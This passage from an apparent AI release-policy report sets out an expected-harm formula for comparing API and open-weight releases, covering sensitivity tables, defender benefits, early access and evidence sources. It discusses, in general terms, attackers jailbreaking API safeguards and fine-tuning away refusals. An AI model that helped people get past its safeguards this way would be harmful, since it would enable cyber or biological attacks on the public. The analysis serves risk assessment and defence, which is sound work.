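Professional teams using the strong API cause most of the remaining damage. Novices cause only about $20,000 of it over two years, so a safety case limited to novices, like the one by Clymer and colleagues, would miss nearly all the risk in this example. Such a case would cover more of the risk in a field where most of the danger comes from giving novices an expert's knowledge.

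### When the verdict flips

Any limit between $11 million and $61 million would give the same six verdicts. The other inputs matter more:

| Release | Input | Value in the example | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, strong API | Professional teams' chance of getting past the safeguards | 20% | Above about 44% |
| Dangerous model, strong API | Chance of theft | 5% | Above about 35% |
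| Dangerous model, strong API | Damage per success by a professional team | $20 million | Above about $41 million |
| Dangerous model, download | Time in use | 2 years | Below about 8 months |
| Weak model, download | Added chance of success, all attackers | 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% | At just over three times these values |

Changing one input at a time makes the strong API look safer than it is. It still passes if either professional teams have a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards or each of their successes costs $30 million. If both are true, the total is $21.1 million and it fails.

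A public jailbreak could also change the verdict on the API release. While the jailbreak works for everyone, the API causes damage at the same rate as the download, an increase of about $2.2 million a month. The API release would exceed its limit if the developer took more than about four months to fix it.

Publishing the weights might also increase the number of attempts. If the number doubled, the factor Anterola and colleagues chose, releasing the weak model for download would still pass, at $12.4 million.

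The time in use is the easiest input to abuse. A developer could argue that only the first seven months count because it expects a rival to publish an equally capable model by then. The dangerous download would then add about $18 million and pass the standard. The standard should therefore count the model's whole useful life, regardless of what others release.

The damage figures could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two, enough to make the strong API fail. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But if the attempts or damage are wrong by the same factor for every attacker, the dangerous download is still about six times as harmful as the strong API. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two forms of release than for showing that either is safe.

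A standard could account for some of this uncertainty by asking developers for a range. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a method that sorts the likelihood and severity of rare events into broad bands, because a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

Mistakes also do more damage with a download. If the strong safeguards turn out to be useless, and the developer notices after three months and withdraws the API, the mistake will have allowed about $8 million of damage. If testers overlook the same dangerous abilities in a model they approve for download, the damage continues for two years and reaches $62 million.

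### Benefits to defenders

Clymer and colleagues point out that better defences reduce either an attacker's chance of success or the damage from a successful attack, and the formula includes both. In the example, the dangerous download would pass if defenders cut the added chance of success by just over two thirds for every type of attacker.

The developer should get credit only for defences that are in place or very likely to be. It should also compare the download with the API, because defenders can use both. If defenders could fix 90% of the flaws through the API, the developer can't count those fixes as a benefit of publishing the weights, but it can count work the API prevents, such as Hugging Face's analysis of attack data that commercial models refused to handle.

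Defences may greatly reduce the damage and still not change the verdict. When Anterola and colleagues assumed that defenders' use of AI would cut the damage from phishing, common malware and similar attacks by 75%, their estimate for public API access fell from $68 billion to $31 billion a year, still far above their $1 billion reference point.

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding weights can hurt defenders more than attackers. A state or a criminal group may be able to steal a comparable model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, keeping the weights private gives attackers an advantage. But releasing the weights also helps opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute, so the argument doesn't settle whether to publish.

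Commey compares permanent restriction, early access for defenders followed by publication, and immediate publication with or without safeguards. Each option was best under some assumptions. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of the input combinations Commey tried from narrow ranges and 32% of those from wide ranges. The answer therefore depends a lot on the ranges someone chooses, and these percentages are not probabilities.

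Commey also gives a formula for the chance that early access helps. Defenders must put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public:

m / (m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a) × w))

Here m is the rate at which defenders finish, a is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and w is the length of the early-access period in years. Suppose defenders need six months on average (m = 2) and attackers need a year (a = 1). Six months of early access gives defenders a 52% chance of being ready in time. With two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3, the chance is 7%.

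General benefits, such as cheaper software or more research, shouldn't offset expected harm in this formula. If they did, a profitable enough model could pass no matter how dangerous it was. Governments can consider such benefits when they choose the limit.

### Moving from an API to a download

A model that meets the standard when served through an API must not be treated as cleared for publication of its weights, because a safety case applies to a particular environment and publishing the weights changes that environment.

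Suppose the developer of the dangerous model with strong API safeguards publishes the weights after a year. Ignoring theft, the API adds $4.5 million in the first year and the download adds $31 million in the second, for a total of about $36 million. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to wait about 19 months to publish, by which time the model would have only five months of useful life left.

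The developer can reuse some evidence in the new test. It already knows what the model can do without refusals, and the estimate of damage per attack may not have changed. But the jailbreak test results no longer apply, and the developer has to find out what malicious fine-tuning could add. The example uses the same added chance of success for both forms of release, which would be too low for the download if fine-tuning made the model better at hacking. The developer also needs a new estimate of the number of attackers. It should start this work well before the planned publication date.

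A model that meets the standard when released as a download will usually meet it as an API too, because the API can only add protection. The exception is a model that few people can run themselves. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so a cheap API could give access to many attackers who couldn't have run the download.

Commey recommends that developers also decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Examples include new weights from another country, a large fall in the cost of running the model, evidence that people have removed its safeguards, and a failure to put promised defences in place.

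### What current tests can supply

Developers can measure some inputs fairly well and can only guess at others.

| Input | Available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting past safeguards, API | Jailbreak tests that record time or money, and tests of account bans | Testers may lack a professional team's time and methods |
| Chance of getting past safeguards, download | Fine-tuning attacks | Few, since the answer is usually close to 100% |
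| Added chance of success | Capability tests without refusals, and trials with people | Tests are simpler than real attacks |
| Attempts a year | Crime records and expert estimates | Many attempts go unnoticed, and the worst kinds are rare |
| Harm per success | Past incidents | Costs vary enormously |
| Time in use | How quickly people abandoned earlier models | Depends on future releases |
| Chance of theft | Security reviews | There is little history to learn from |

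Even the added chance of success can be far off. Anterola and colleagues used a 60% chance for attacks on large company networks because Mythos Preview had completed six of ten runs on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network. When they instead multiplied estimates for each stage of a similar attack, they got 8.4%. They don't explain the sevenfold difference. If the added chances in the example were seven times too high, the dangerous download would cause about $9 million of damage instead of $62 million and would pass.

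There have been too few biological attacks to estimate most of these inputs from past cases. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. In the formula, such a forecast replaces the attempts and the chance of success with one expert judgment. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also uses expert judgment, along with historical cases and comparisons with similar events, to turn test results into estimates of risk.

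A government or standards body should set the number of attempts, the harm per success and the time in use, and publish its reasons. Developers would then supply only the inputs that depend on their own models and security. If developers chose all the inputs themselves, one whose model was slightly over the limit could get it approved by assuming fewer attempts.
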